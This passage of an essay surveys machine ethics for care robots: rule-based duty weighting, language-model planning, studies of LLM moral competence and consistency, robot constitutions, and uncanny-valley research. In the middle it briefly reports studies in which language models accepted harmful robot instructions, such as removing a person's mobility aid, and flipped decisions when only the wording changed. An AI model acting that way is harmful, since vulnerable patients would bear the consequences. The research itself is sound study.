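These programs score what an action does to a patient but not the intention behind it. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević and the bioethicist Éric Racine include intentions in their agent-deed-consequence model. According to "The ADC of Moral Judgment" (2014), people intuitively evaluate the agent's character and intentions, the deed and its consequences, and combine these into one judgement. The three parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Good intentions and a good result can make a bad deed more acceptable.

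For example, a carer might tell a woman with dementia that her dead husband is on his way. People would probably judge this lie less harshly if the carer wanted to calm her than if the carer wanted to finish the shift early. MedEthEx could not represent this difference, because its scores for harm, benefit and autonomy would be the same in both cases.

Dubljević, Sebastian Sattler and Racine tested the model in 2018 with short stories in which they varied all three parts. In a low-stakes story, people judged more favourably when the agent, deed or consequence was better. In a high-stakes story, the parts differed in how strongly they affected people's judgements. Weights that an engineer derived from minor incidents might therefore be wrong in an emergency.

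Dubljević later proposed using the model in self-driving cars. How to apply it to a care robot is less clear, because the robot may have no intentions to evaluate. The robot could instead consider the intentions of the person giving it an order, such as a visitor who asks it to open the medicine drawer. If each of the model's three parts is either good or bad, there are eight combinations. The model gives a clear judgment in the two where all three parts agree, but the other six need weights. Those weights could come from studies of how people judge, but such studies would not show whether people judge well.

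### What became of the method?

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) survey many approaches to machine ethics in *Computational Machine Ethics*. They list the Andersons' approach among systems guided by Ross's duties and the principles of medical ethics. Other systems follow Kant's categorical imperative, calculate consequences, model virtues or learn from examples. They still consider it an open question who should define what is ethical for a machine, and how to check that it behaves accordingly.

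Some recent work on care robots has gone back to having people settle conflicts between duties in advance. De Sanctis and colleagues did this for their rehabilitation robot in 2026. Their table of principles resembles the Andersons' scores, but the team itself decided how to balance the principles, clause by clause, and the robot does not learn from cases.

Other projects in the survey train programs on large collections of judgements by members of the public. These programs have far more than four cases to learn from, and the cases can be in ordinary language, so nobody has to score each duty by hand. But the programs learn whatever those people thought, even about questions the Andersons would not have let a machine decide.

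## Can language models supply the flexibility that rules lack?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, answers in ordinary language and can direct a robot. It can respond without anyone first scoring a patient's situation from −2 to +2, and it can take account of facts that its makers never listed. Recent models are good at identifying what matters in a situation from a written description. Their decisions are much less consistent, and can change when someone merely rewords the description.

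### From a request to a movement

In the shared room where a man asks for his curtains to be open while a nurse washes the patient in the next bed, a robot with a language model could work like this:

1. Speech recognition software turns the man's words into text.
2. A model that handles images as well as text describes what the camera shows, such as two beds, a nurse with a basin and a folded screen.
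3. The language model receives the request, the description, the care home's instructions and a list of actions the robot can perform, such as "go to", "pull", "say" and "call a nurse".
4. It writes a plan using those actions. The robot will ask the man to wait a moment, pull the screen around the other bed and then open the curtains.
5. Ordinary control software works out the path, the grip and the force for each action.
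6. The camera shows the result, and the model changes the plan if, for instance, the screen is stuck.

The curtain rules didn't fit this case well, but a language model doesn't need a rule that mentions the screen. Its training text contains many accounts of hospitals, washing and embarrassment, and it can apply them to a request that nobody anticipated.

However, a good plan depends on an accurate description. If the image model fails to detect the patient behind the nurse, the robot may open the curtains right away. The language model may also plan a step that the robot can't perform, or mention a screen that isn't there.

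Some robots use a single network to turn images and words directly into movements. This can help a robot adjust its grip when a patient shifts, but it may leave engineers without a written plan to inspect. When there is a plan, a separate program can check each step against a few fixed rules before the robot moves.

### Good answers and moral competence

If the woman asks when Peter is coming, a language model might reply with a gentle question about her husband. It might do this because the question suits her, or because advice for dementia carers often recommends such questions. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate.

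The roadmap describes three obstacles to finding out which of the two a model has. One, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Training data includes most published moral puzzles along with the experts' answers, so a good score on those puzzles is weak evidence of understanding. The roadmap recommends testing models on new questions that they cannot answer by recalling old ones.

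Soffer, Sorin and colleagues showed why in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025) by changing familiar puzzles so that the usual answer no longer fitted. In the usual version of one, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. The altered version stated that the parents had agreed to the transfusion, yet models still recommended overriding their refusal. These models are older than those in the 2026 experiments below, so the result doesn't establish that current models make the same mistake. The mistake would be dangerous in a hospital, because a robot would act on the textbook case instead of the patient's actual circumstances.

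Haas and colleagues call another obstacle moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a decision and their importance depends on the context. May gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test therefore changes relevant and irrelevant details separately. The robot's reply should change if the woman asks outright whether Peter is dead, but not if she is wearing a different cardigan. Models sometimes fail even simpler checks. UAB Reporter describes research in which they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply in a few words.

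The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism: people and cultures hold different moral views. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) compared models' advice on real dilemmas with people's judgements. The models agreed with people when people agreed with one another, but missed much of the disagreement when people were divided, and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. This could help a robot that works with families who differ on who should hear a terminal diagnosis first, although the robot would still need to find out which view a particular family holds.

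Endorsing a value is also easier than applying it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether models share people's moral priorities and neglected whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. A model could rate dignity highly on every questionnaire and still send the robot into the bathroom behind a man who had asked it to wait outside.

### Do models notice what matters?

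Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested five abilities separately, including the ability to recognise that more information is needed. Six models and members of the public answered the same 12 moral cases from earlier research. Another 590 people then chose the better of two answers for each ability. In a second experiment, the team used 12 new cases with less moral language and more irrelevant detail, and added answers from professional philosophers.

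| Ability | Familiar cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters morally | Four models beat the public | Three models did worse than the public |
| Weighing its importance | Three models beat the public | Two models did worse |
| Giving reasons why it matters | One model beat the public | No clear difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | One model beat the public | No clear difference |
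| Noticing missing information | Four models beat the public | One model beat the public |

The reversal in the top row is important for care, because patients don't present their problems as tidy moral cases. It is also smaller than it sounds. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β and sets the public's strength at zero. The chance that a model's answer beats the public's is then:

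P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst result for identifying moral features in the new cases (β = −0.35), which means its answers would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with the public's. GPT-4o had the best result in the familiar cases (β = 0.33), which means its answers would win about 58 per cent. Both rates are fairly close to 50 per cent.

The human answers also had an advantage, since the researchers picked the best of several for each case. The philosophers' answers were chosen the same way but did no better than the public's on any of the five abilities. This could mean that ordinary people reason about everyday cases as well as philosophers do, or that the judges, who were also members of the public, didn't reward what philosophers do well. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the judges too.

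Several of the same researchers later tested newer models and reached a more favourable conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases on topics ranging from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant material, such as an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated conversation. If a model can identify the relevant features, its two lists should be roughly the same.

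The team compared the lists using software that represents each feature as a long series of numbers and measures how closely two features agree in meaning. Identical features score 1. Lists from unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Lists from the same case, with and without the irrelevant material, averaged 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model scored far lower on this comparison, sometimes no higher than for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failures.

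The program finds the closest match for each feature and averages the results, so it could still miss the failure that matters most on a ward, the loss of a single crucial feature. Suppose a robot brings breakfast to a woman whose neighbour died in the night, and a model lists ten features of the situation. After someone adds irrelevant details, nine features still have matches of 0.88, but the death has disappeared from the list and its closest match scores only 0.60. The robot would then play the cheerful music, yet the average would fall only from 0.88 to 0.852, well within the range that the team reports as stable.

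Kilov and colleagues recognise the related weakness that a model would look perfectly stable, without being sensitive to anything, if it gave the same vague list for every version of a case. They also limit their claim to reasoning about written cases.

The two experiments differ in their models, cases and scoring, so newer models may not fully explain the better result. The 2025 judges compared models' answers with people's, while the 2026 software compared each model with itself. A model could fall slightly behind people in messy cases and still be very consistent. To measure progress, somebody would have to give the old and new models the same cases and score them the same way.

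### How much depends on the scoring?

Another disagreement has more to do with how answers are scored. MoReBench is a set of moral dilemmas, each with criteria that philosophers wrote for marking answers. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that the philosophers had been asked to list everything a good analysis should contain, while the models had been asked for an open-ended answer, which can be good without covering every point.

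They therefore gave models the philosophers' task. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, weighted by importance. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9. Lists by four much smaller models were almost as good, covering 81.2 to 86.2 per cent, although these models' open-ended answers scored below 60.

Zhu and Lazar also found that some criteria combined two requirements, such as that a solution should be "suitable and humane", so an answer that met only one of them failed. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria that were too specific to be fair, and a second model checked the changes. This changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria, or 44 per cent, and the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

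That is good evidence that the original scores underestimated the models, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, because easier criteria raise scores whether or not the reasoning is good. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria and was also one of the models tested. After the changes, it scored 89.9 and the far smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0. It is more plausible that the revised test no longer separates the two models than that they are about equally good at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar say that the test can't show whether a recommendation follows logically from the considerations before it.

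The models' lists included points that the philosophers had left out. The 11 main models together produced 5,748 such points in 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers had many points of their own, while 2,542 of the philosophers' points were missing from the models' lists. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about how to reason or present the answer, and these might not count as moral considerations. But the models' lists also included deception, dignity and shame more often than the philosophers' lists did. These concerns are easy to overlook when designing a robot that washes people or reminds them to wash.

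A list of considerations would help a nurse check whether she had forgotten anything. A robot also has to act on the list, and a longer list gives it more to weigh.

### From judgement to decision

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested whether models' decisions follow from their moral judgements the way people's do. In their main scenario, two patients need the same donated kidney. Patient A has always lived healthily, while Patient B has drunk heavily, taken drugs or smoked. The team tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. They compared these 19 versions with participants in an earlier study.

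Models and people held Patient B almost equally responsible for the harmful behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but they differed on who should get the kidney. When Patient B had already given up the habit, 67.6 per cent of people would give the kidney to Patient A. Models with extended reasoning chose Patient A only 9.4 per cent of the time, and the other models 24.7 per cent. Most model versions nearly always chose to let chance decide. Models also rated it more unfair than people did to decide based on Patient B's behaviour, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9.

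In the reasoning they wrote out before answering, the models mostly still described Patient B as responsible but set this aside for the sake of equal treatment. They also assigned him much less blame if he had had no way of learning about the risks, which made little difference to how much people blamed him.

The models' choices don't show a failure of moral competence merely because most people chose differently. Many ethicists would agree that a patient's past behaviour shouldn't determine his treatment, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the public is right. The difference still matters for a hospital, because a doctor who sees that a model's assessment of a patient's responsibility matches her own might wrongly expect its choice of what to do to match as well.

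A nursing robot is more likely to have to divide its time between patients than to decide who gets a kidney. If two patients ring at once, equal treatment is a sensible starting point, but one of them may be choking and need help first. The experiment deliberately made the two patients medically alike, so it can't show whether the models would choose by need rather than by chance when one patient's need is greater.

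### What happens when someone rewords the situation?

Hosseini and colleagues' models kept to much the same principle in different medical settings, but models have been far less consistent elsewhere. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models in three simulated jobs where they could use software tools. In the job closest to care, a support agent has to flag customers who might need a better plan. The customer in this scenario is elderly and confused, and has already refused an upgrade because she can't afford it.

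The researchers wrote five versions of each situation that differed only in wording. They also raised the stakes in five steps, in this case from a trivial extra fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Each model faced each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Reassuringly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it was cheapest and in 2 per cent when it was most expensive. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price.

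Wording had a larger effect than it should. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording moved the rate of acting by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest difference was 99 points, so the model almost always acted with one wording and almost never with another.

Libert and colleagues combine four measures into one score:

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4)

S measures how stable decisions are when only the wording changes. M measures whether decisions move in one direction as the stakes rise. D measures decisiveness, and is 0 for a model that acts in half of all identical runs, 0.64 for one that acts in nine out of ten, and 1 for one that always or never acts. P measures whether the model takes the right option once everyone involved agrees on it and the relevant authority permits it. A negative P counts as zero, and a zero on any measure makes the whole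 score zero. The models' averages across the three jobs ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and a good score in one job didn't predict a good score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when dealing with a chemical leak and 0.21 when answering questions about a bank's use of data.

These results seem to contradict the stable lists in the 1,000-case test. Differences between the models can't explain this, because GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus took part in both experiments. Adding irrelevant material hardly changed the content of their lists of moral features, but rewording the situation changed their decisions by as much as 97, 86 and 55 points respectively. The different tasks can explain at least part of this, because a model can recognise the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently. A study by Shaw and colleagues, which Zhu and Lazar mention, fits this explanation. Irrelevant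 emotional passages shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent in that study, but passages from it left the lists of features largely unchanged in the 1,000-case test.

The settings may have contributed too. The models that made the lists used a high level of reasoning, while Libert and colleagues forced a choice between two options under time pressure. They also tested only three scripted jobs. But a robot often has to choose quickly, and patients phrase the same request in different ways. A man who says "I'd rather you waited outside" and one who says "don't come in" should get the same privacy. No language model in this experiment was nearly as predictable across all three jobs as the rehabilitation robot's program of nine fixed rules.

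Predictability alone isn't enough, since a robot that refused every request would be perfectly stable. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to score well on their measures might push them towards rigid rules with listed exceptions. The models would then lose the flexibility that makes them attractive.

Some requests should have the same answer however people phrase them. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), asked language models about instructions that a robot might receive around people. The models accepted harmful ones, including taking away a person's mobility aid. These models predate the 2026 experiments, and later ones may refuse such instructions. A manufacturer would need to test its own robot with many wordings of the same command.

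### A constitution for a robot

Engineers can give a language model principles written in ordinary language, often called a constitution, and have it check a proposed action against them. Google DeepMind researchers developed this idea for robots in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Semantic safety concerns dangers that a robot can recognise only by understanding what things are and what they are for. For example, a robot can carry a bottle of bleach without bumping into anyone and still cause harm by putting it beside a confused patient's glass.

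Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey a few abstract laws that people wrote. The DeepMind team instead had AI models produce rules from examples of undesirable situations and then summarise those rules into a constitution. The team also released ASIMOV, a set of test questions with text and images, and used it to compare many constitutions.

The team then automated the amendments. Suppose the constitution forbids the robot from leaving hot soup within a patient's reach. A model could propose a variation in which a hungry patient is sitting up and has asked for the soup. The rule gives the wrong answer here, so the model rewrites it, perhaps to forbid leaving anything where it might injure someone who can't handle it safely. The researchers report that amendments can bring the answers from both human-written and model-written constitutions closer to the desired ones. Amendments also tend to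 make constitutions more general.

A general principle avoids the long chain of exceptions that the curtain rule has, but it leaves more to the model's judgement. To apply the amended soup rule, the robot has to judge whether this patient can handle a hot bowl today, and its answer might depend on how someone describes her.

General principles can conflict as well. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the principles Anthropic publishes for its AI models, points out that words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" don't form a consistent moral code. When the woman asks whether Peter is dead, the most honest answer may not be the least harmful one. A constitution can specify which principle takes priority, but that is open to the same objection as any fixed ranking. If the choice is left to the model, it may answer the same question differently at different times.

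A few fixed rules could still keep the medicine drawer locked while the language model decides how to comfort a man in pain.

### Which skills are now within reach?

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, whereas a robot in a patient's room must also deal with sights, sounds and movement. Zhu and Lazar cite a test called EgoNormia, in which models judged what behaviour was appropriate in videos filmed from a person's point of view. The models did far worse than humans, although the test dates from 2025. A companion robot also talks to the same person for weeks, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that models can become less accurate in long conversations.

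The table gives a rough assessment of the skills that a nursing robot would need.

| Skill | With written descriptions | With a patient in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing norms and moral words | Attainable now, even for fairly small models | The robot still has to learn local rules and the patient's own wishes |
| Noticing what matters | Good in recent models, though tests could miss one vital omission | Much less certain, because the robot has to see or hear the fact first |
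| Noticing missing information | Promising but uneven | The robot must also decide to ask before it acts |
| Weighing considerations | Models can give reasonable answers, sometimes different from the public's | Doubtful while wording can change the decision |
| Acting consistently | Poor in the simulated jobs | Fixed rules can protect against some dangerous actions |
| Explaining a decision | Models write clear reasons | Staff would need to check that the reasons match what the robot did and why |
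| Manner and attentiveness over time | Conversations can test tone, but not touch | The written tests provide almost no evidence |

The first two rows describe an advance over fixed rules and over programs that depend on someone else's scores. A robot that knows about the son called Peter could connect him with the woman's question without a rule telling it to. It might also ask whom she means. Mistakes in these conversational tasks are often easy to correct, so a language model's flexibility is better used here than in a decision about morphine.

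## Why might a robot with partial moral skill make people uneasy?

A robot that talks gently with a woman about her dead husband may still misjudge what she needs an hour later. Bendel suspected that people would find a machine with so little moral skill uncanny as well as inadequate. He borrowed the idea of the uncanny valley from a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, which discusses artificial hands, puppets and smiles but doesn't mention morality.

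### Mori's curve

Mori's graph in *The Uncanny Valley* (2012, authorised translation) has human likeness on the horizontal axis and *shinwakan*, a word he coined that is now translated as "affinity", on the vertical axis. An industrial robot arm lies near the origin, because it looks little like a person and hardly anyone feels anything for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first hill. As likeness increases further, affinity suddenly drops below zero, then climbs to its highest point for a healthy human being. Mori put an artificial hand near the bottom of the dip. It looks real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip.

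Movement makes the hills on Mori's uncanny valley graph higher and the valley deeper. Mori describes a robot whose face had 29 pairs of artificial muscles, shown at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka. Its designer found that the smile turned creepy at half speed, although the face was the same. This gives some support for extending the idea from looks to behaviour, but the timing of a smile is very different from a decision about a patient.

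Mori had no measurements to support the uncanny valley. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Kageki (2012), he traced the idea to his childhood dislike of wax figures, called it his intuition, and said he had meant it as advice to designers rather than a scientific statement. Robertson complains in *No Place for Robots* that it has since acquired an almost "natural-law" status.

### How strong is the evidence?

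Experiments find that people react badly to some almost human figures. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 results from 72 studies. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g of 1.01, which means the difference between the two average ratings was about the same size as the typical spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the eerie figure would be worse than one of its comparison about 76 per cent of the time.

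That figure is probably too high. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers don't publish weak results. When Diel and colleagues removed the least precise 27 per cent of results, g fell to 0.68, which corresponds to about 68 per cent. The effect is also larger when the comparison is a human or something close to one (1.34) than when it is a less humanlike figure (0.64). The smaller effect is more relevant to a hospital buying a robot, because the hospital is choosing between an android and a plainer machine.

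Most of these experiments used pictures, videos or altered faces. Only one paper in the analysis had people meet the machines in person, and its results were not statistically significant. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) included only real robots and images of them. It combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots for human likeness and likeability. People liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to medium, but the studies had used too few highly humanlike robots to show whether liking then fell. Moving robots seemed more human than still ones but not necessarily more likeable.

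The two analyses are compatible because one includes many artificial faces that no robot has. Together they support Mori's first hill for real robots but leave his valley uncertain. They provide little evidence about moral behaviour. Diel and colleagues list ten techniques for creating eerie figures, such as distorting a face or voice, but none involves changing a robot's decisions. Mara and colleagues mention newer research, based partly on written descriptions, on robots that behave like humans, whatever they look like.

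### Four explanations and what they predict

Mori guessed that eeriness is part of a self-preservation instinct that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. Later researchers have proposed more specific causes, mostly to explain reactions to faces, bodies and voices. The last column of the table extends four of these explanations to moral behaviour.

| Explanation | What makes a figure eerie | What this would mean for moral behaviour |
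|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of categorising | People can't settle whether it is a human or a machine | Unease is greatest when the robot decides like a nurse about half the time, and fades once people are sure what it is |
| Mismatched realism | Some features are realistic and others are not | Crude decisions are eerie in a robot with a warm, natural voice, but not in one that sounds like a machine |
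| Attribution of feeling | A machine seems to feel, or a human seems not to | Comforting a patient can be eerie even when the robot does it perfectly |
| Violated expectations | It does not look or behave as people expected | The same mistake is eerier after a week of good decisions than on the first day |

People take longer to classify eerie figures, which fits the first explanation, but slow classification could accompany the eeriness without causing it. Karl MacDorman and Debaleena Chattopadhyay argued in 2016 that inconsistent realism causes the eeriness instead. On average, however, the experiments that Diel and colleagues analysed found no significant effect from swapping features between different kinds of face, or from giving a figure the wrong kind of voice. Those experiments did not test a mismatch between a robot's manner and its decisions, so that kind of mismatch could still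 make people uneasy.

In 2012, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that machines make people uneasy when they seem able to feel. They tested this with videos of an android and a written description of a supercomputer, which has no face to look wrong. In the meta-analysis, measures of whether a figure seemed alive or had a mind produced a large average effect, but including a single contrary result made it nonsignificant. If Gray and Wegner are right, engineers could not remove the unease by improving a robot's moral skills. A robot that comforted people better would seem to feel more, so it might disturb them more.

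Bendel's conjecture fits best with the explanation that violated expectations cause unease, because he starts from what people expect of a robot with moral skills. But a patient would probably be pleased if a robot unexpectedly brought her the right newspaper, so this explanation has to specify which surprises are disturbing and why.

### From one good decision to the next

Suppose that at four o'clock the woman asks when Peter is coming. The robot asks what she and Peter used to do in the evenings, and listens to her answer. Her daughter overhears and is impressed. At five, the woman finds Peter's watch in a drawer and starts to cry, and the robot announces in the same warm voice that it is time for the quiz.

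By then the daughter has come to expect tact. She would have good reason to expect it from a human nurse, because someone who handles grief well at four o'clock will almost certainly use the same abilities to notice tears at five. A robot can have one of these skills without the other. It might respond excellently to questions about Peter but have no way to connect crying with the quiz. The language models that Libert and colleagues tested were uneven in a similar way.

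If a kitchen timer had gone off while her mother was crying, the daughter would have thought nothing of it. She might have seen the robot's quiz announcement the same way if it had only ever announced quizzes. But after the conversation at four, it can look as if the robot understood grief and carried on regardless. That would be callous in a human carer, and alarming if her mother depended on that person. It also resembles the other half of Gray and Wegner's explanation, the human who seems to feel nothing.

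A missing rule could plausibly come to look like a flaw in the robot's character in this way, but the explanation could fail at several points. The daughter might have concluded only that the robot was good at talking about Peter at four. She might have known enough about software to suspect a bug at five. Or she might have thought the robot callous and been angry with it without finding it eerie.

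Bendel's conjecture also depends on how much people infer from a little skill. Suppose care involves ten equally common kinds of situation, and the robot handles some of them well and always fails in the others. Suppose also that unease equals the chance of success people expect multiplied by the robot's actual chance of failure, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare people who expect exactly as much as the robot can do with people who expect it to handle everything once they have seen it handle one situation well.

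| Kinds of situation handled well | Unease if expectations match the robot's skill | Unease if one success raises expectations to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If people's expectations match a machine's moral skill, unease peaks at middling skill and very simple moral machines cause little unease, but if one success is enough to convince people of its moral skill, the simplest machines cause the most. Bendel was worried about very simple machines, so his conjecture depends on something close to the second pattern. Mori's curve doesn't support that pattern, because its valley comes late, when human likeness is almost complete. By analogy, a robot with one or two moral rules would still be on the first hill, before the valley.

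People probably fall somewhere between the two patterns, and their expectations change with experience. After the robot has interrupted her mother's crying a few times, the daughter will expect less of it. Unease that depends on high expectations should fade as a result, but by then she may no longer want the robot in the house.

### Is it eeriness or something else?

The daughter could react to the quiz in several ways that are easy to confuse. She would be disappointed if the robot did less than she had hoped. If she distrusted it, she would expect more mistakes and stop leaving her mother alone with it. If she were angry, she would believe that someone had wronged her mother, and she might blame the robot, the manufacturer or herself for buying it. If she found the robot eerie, she would have a creepy feeling that something was wrong with the robot itself, which she could have before it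 made any mistake. Only eeriness would be evidence of an uncanny valley, but distrust might affect her mother's care more.

Questionnaires can separate these reactions to some extent. Diel and colleagues point out that a figure can score low on pleasantness or likeability without being uncanny. A researcher who asks only how much people like a robot therefore can't tell whether they find it eerie or merely useless. In one analysis that Diel and colleagues describe, "uncanny" and "eerie" went together with words about threat, while "strange" and "unfamiliar" went with words about anxiety. Ratings of trust showed an uncanny valley effect, but the amount of money people entrusted to a figure in an investment game showed no significant effect.

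Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, measured eeriness and anger separately. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos in which humans abused a robot. One robot looked like a spider, another had two legs and a basic humanlike form, and the third was a full humanoid. The two-legged robot caused more of a spine-tingling feeling than either of the others, but people who saw it reported about as much anger as people who saw the humanoid (4.19 and 4.12). Both groups reported more anger than people who saw the spider-like robot (3.04).

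Yang and colleagues see a clear uncanny valley in their results, but the support is mixed. Participants did not rate the two-legged robot as significantly eerier or less human than the humanoid. The abuse also differed, with people breaking the spider's legs, kicking the two-legged robot and taunting the humanoid. Most importantly, the robots were victims, and the anger was about how people treated them. A daughter whose mother has been hurt by a robot's decision might respond quite differently.

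### Cross the valley or stay out of it?

If partial moral skill makes people uneasy, one remedy would be to complete it. Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue in *The Virtuous Machine* that the uncanny valley covers behaviour as well as looks, and that a mismatch between the two is more disturbing than a face that is slightly wrong. Industrial robots and robot vacuum cleaners avoid the problem because they look and act like machines. Other robots that enter people's living rooms may look more capable than they are, and Berberich and Diepold expect people to reject them. They think virtuous behaviour is the last thing such robots need to cross the valley.

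Berberich and Diepold's proposal follows Aristotle, who thought people become virtuous through practice. Engineers would first build a robot that can form good habits, then let it learn from experience and from morally exemplary people. The robot would count as moral if nobody could tell its behaviour from a human's. Berberich and Diepold argue for this approach but did not test it on users.

It places the danger at the opposite end of the curve from Bendel's very simple machines. It also has a practical difficulty, because a robot that learns virtue by practising would have only partial skill for much of that time. Good behaviour would not be enough to reach the far side of Mori's valley, since a virtuous robot could still have a cold, limp hand. If Gray and Wegner are right, a machine that seemed as compassionate as a good nurse might be the eeriest of all.

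Mori instead recommended that designers aim for the first hill, where robots look moderately human, or deliberately choose a nonhuman form. His example was glasses, which look nothing like eyes but can still be attractive. More than 40 years later, he told Kageki that he still saw no reason to risk the valley. He compared the attempt to carving a statue of Buddha, which the last touch of the knife may ruin.

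Paro, a robotic seal that has comforted patients in Japan and Europe for years, looks like a success for this approach. It responds to its name, remembers how people have treated it, and uses noises and movements to express feelings. In his chapter of the collection by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Bendel writes that patients accept Paro readily because its nonhuman appearance does not raise high expectations, which avoids the uncanny valley effect. He cites no study for this explanation, but it is plausible, since few patients have ever held a real seal to compare Paro with.

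A nonhuman form does not by itself prevent unease. Diel and colleagues found four studies that used animal figures, and all 18 of their results showed a significant uncanny effect, with an average g of 1.94. According to Gray and Wegner, the apparent feelings of Paro, a robot seal, should also be eerie, unless people think of them as they think of a toy's.

More importantly for Bendel's conjecture, Paro doesn't look human, but unlike a nursing robot, it also doesn't make decisions about anyone's medicine, privacy or safety. We therefore can't tell from its popularity whether a nonhuman body would prevent unease about a robot that did make such decisions. A better comparison would be a robotic seal that also reminded patients to take their tablets, sometimes while they were crying.

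### Modest looks and modest claims

Some people would prefer robots to look like machines for a reason unrelated to skill. Smoła, Młoźniak and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, interviewed 50 people in Poland, some of whom thought a robot should never have a human appearance or voice. "Let a robot be a robot," one of them said. The researchers interpret this as a fear of being deceived about what is human. Some participants were also troubled that robots lack certain abilities, such as taking responsibility, and looking more like a machine would not change that. None of the participants had dealt with such robots, so their reactions to a real one could differ.

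A plain body can lower people's expectations on the first day. It has less influence after the robot has answered questions about Peter tactfully for several weeks, because people then judge it by what it has done. A language model makes this more likely, since even a robot that looks like a trolley can now speak like a sympathetic nurse. The quiz could shock the daughter as much as it would if the robot had a face.

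A plain appearance can also hide a problem without solving it. A plain robot that fails to notice a patient's pain leaves him in as much pain as an android would. Unease sometimes makes people check on a faulty machine, but people may not feel uneasy about a robot they never expected to notice pain, so a nurse might not look into the failure.

Accurate claims about the robot's abilities are more useful, because they change what people do as well as what they feel. If the manufacturer tells the daughter that the robot can talk about familiar subjects but can't tell when someone is upset, she can switch off the quiz on bad days or ask a neighbour to look in. The claim has to be specific, because "This robot may make mistakes" is true of any robot and wouldn't help her know which situations to watch for.

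Her mother may not remember any such explanation, so the robot's limits would have to be obvious from its behavior, perhaps through a mechanical voice and a few fixed phrases. She would then expect less of it, but it would also be worse at talking to her about Peter.

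## Does a robot's appearance change how its moral decisions are judged?

A plain body or a mechanical voice may lower people's expectations of a robot, and might also change how they judge its decisions. For example, if a robot refuses to give a patient a second tablet, the patient's daughter could find the refusal sensible if the robot looks like a trolley but cold if it has a human face.

Psychologists have studied such judgements mostly with trolley dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Sacrificing the one is called the utilitarian decision, and letting the others die is called deontological because it follows the rule against killing.

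### Blaming a robot for standing by

People judge some decisions differently when a robot makes them instead of a human, a finding called the human-robot asymmetry. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported it in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, based on two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed the robot more for refusing.

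A year later, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz examined whether this depends on the robot people have in mind. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. Either a repairman, a robot, or an AI system without a robot body can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others saw a humanoid one, but the text was the same for both.

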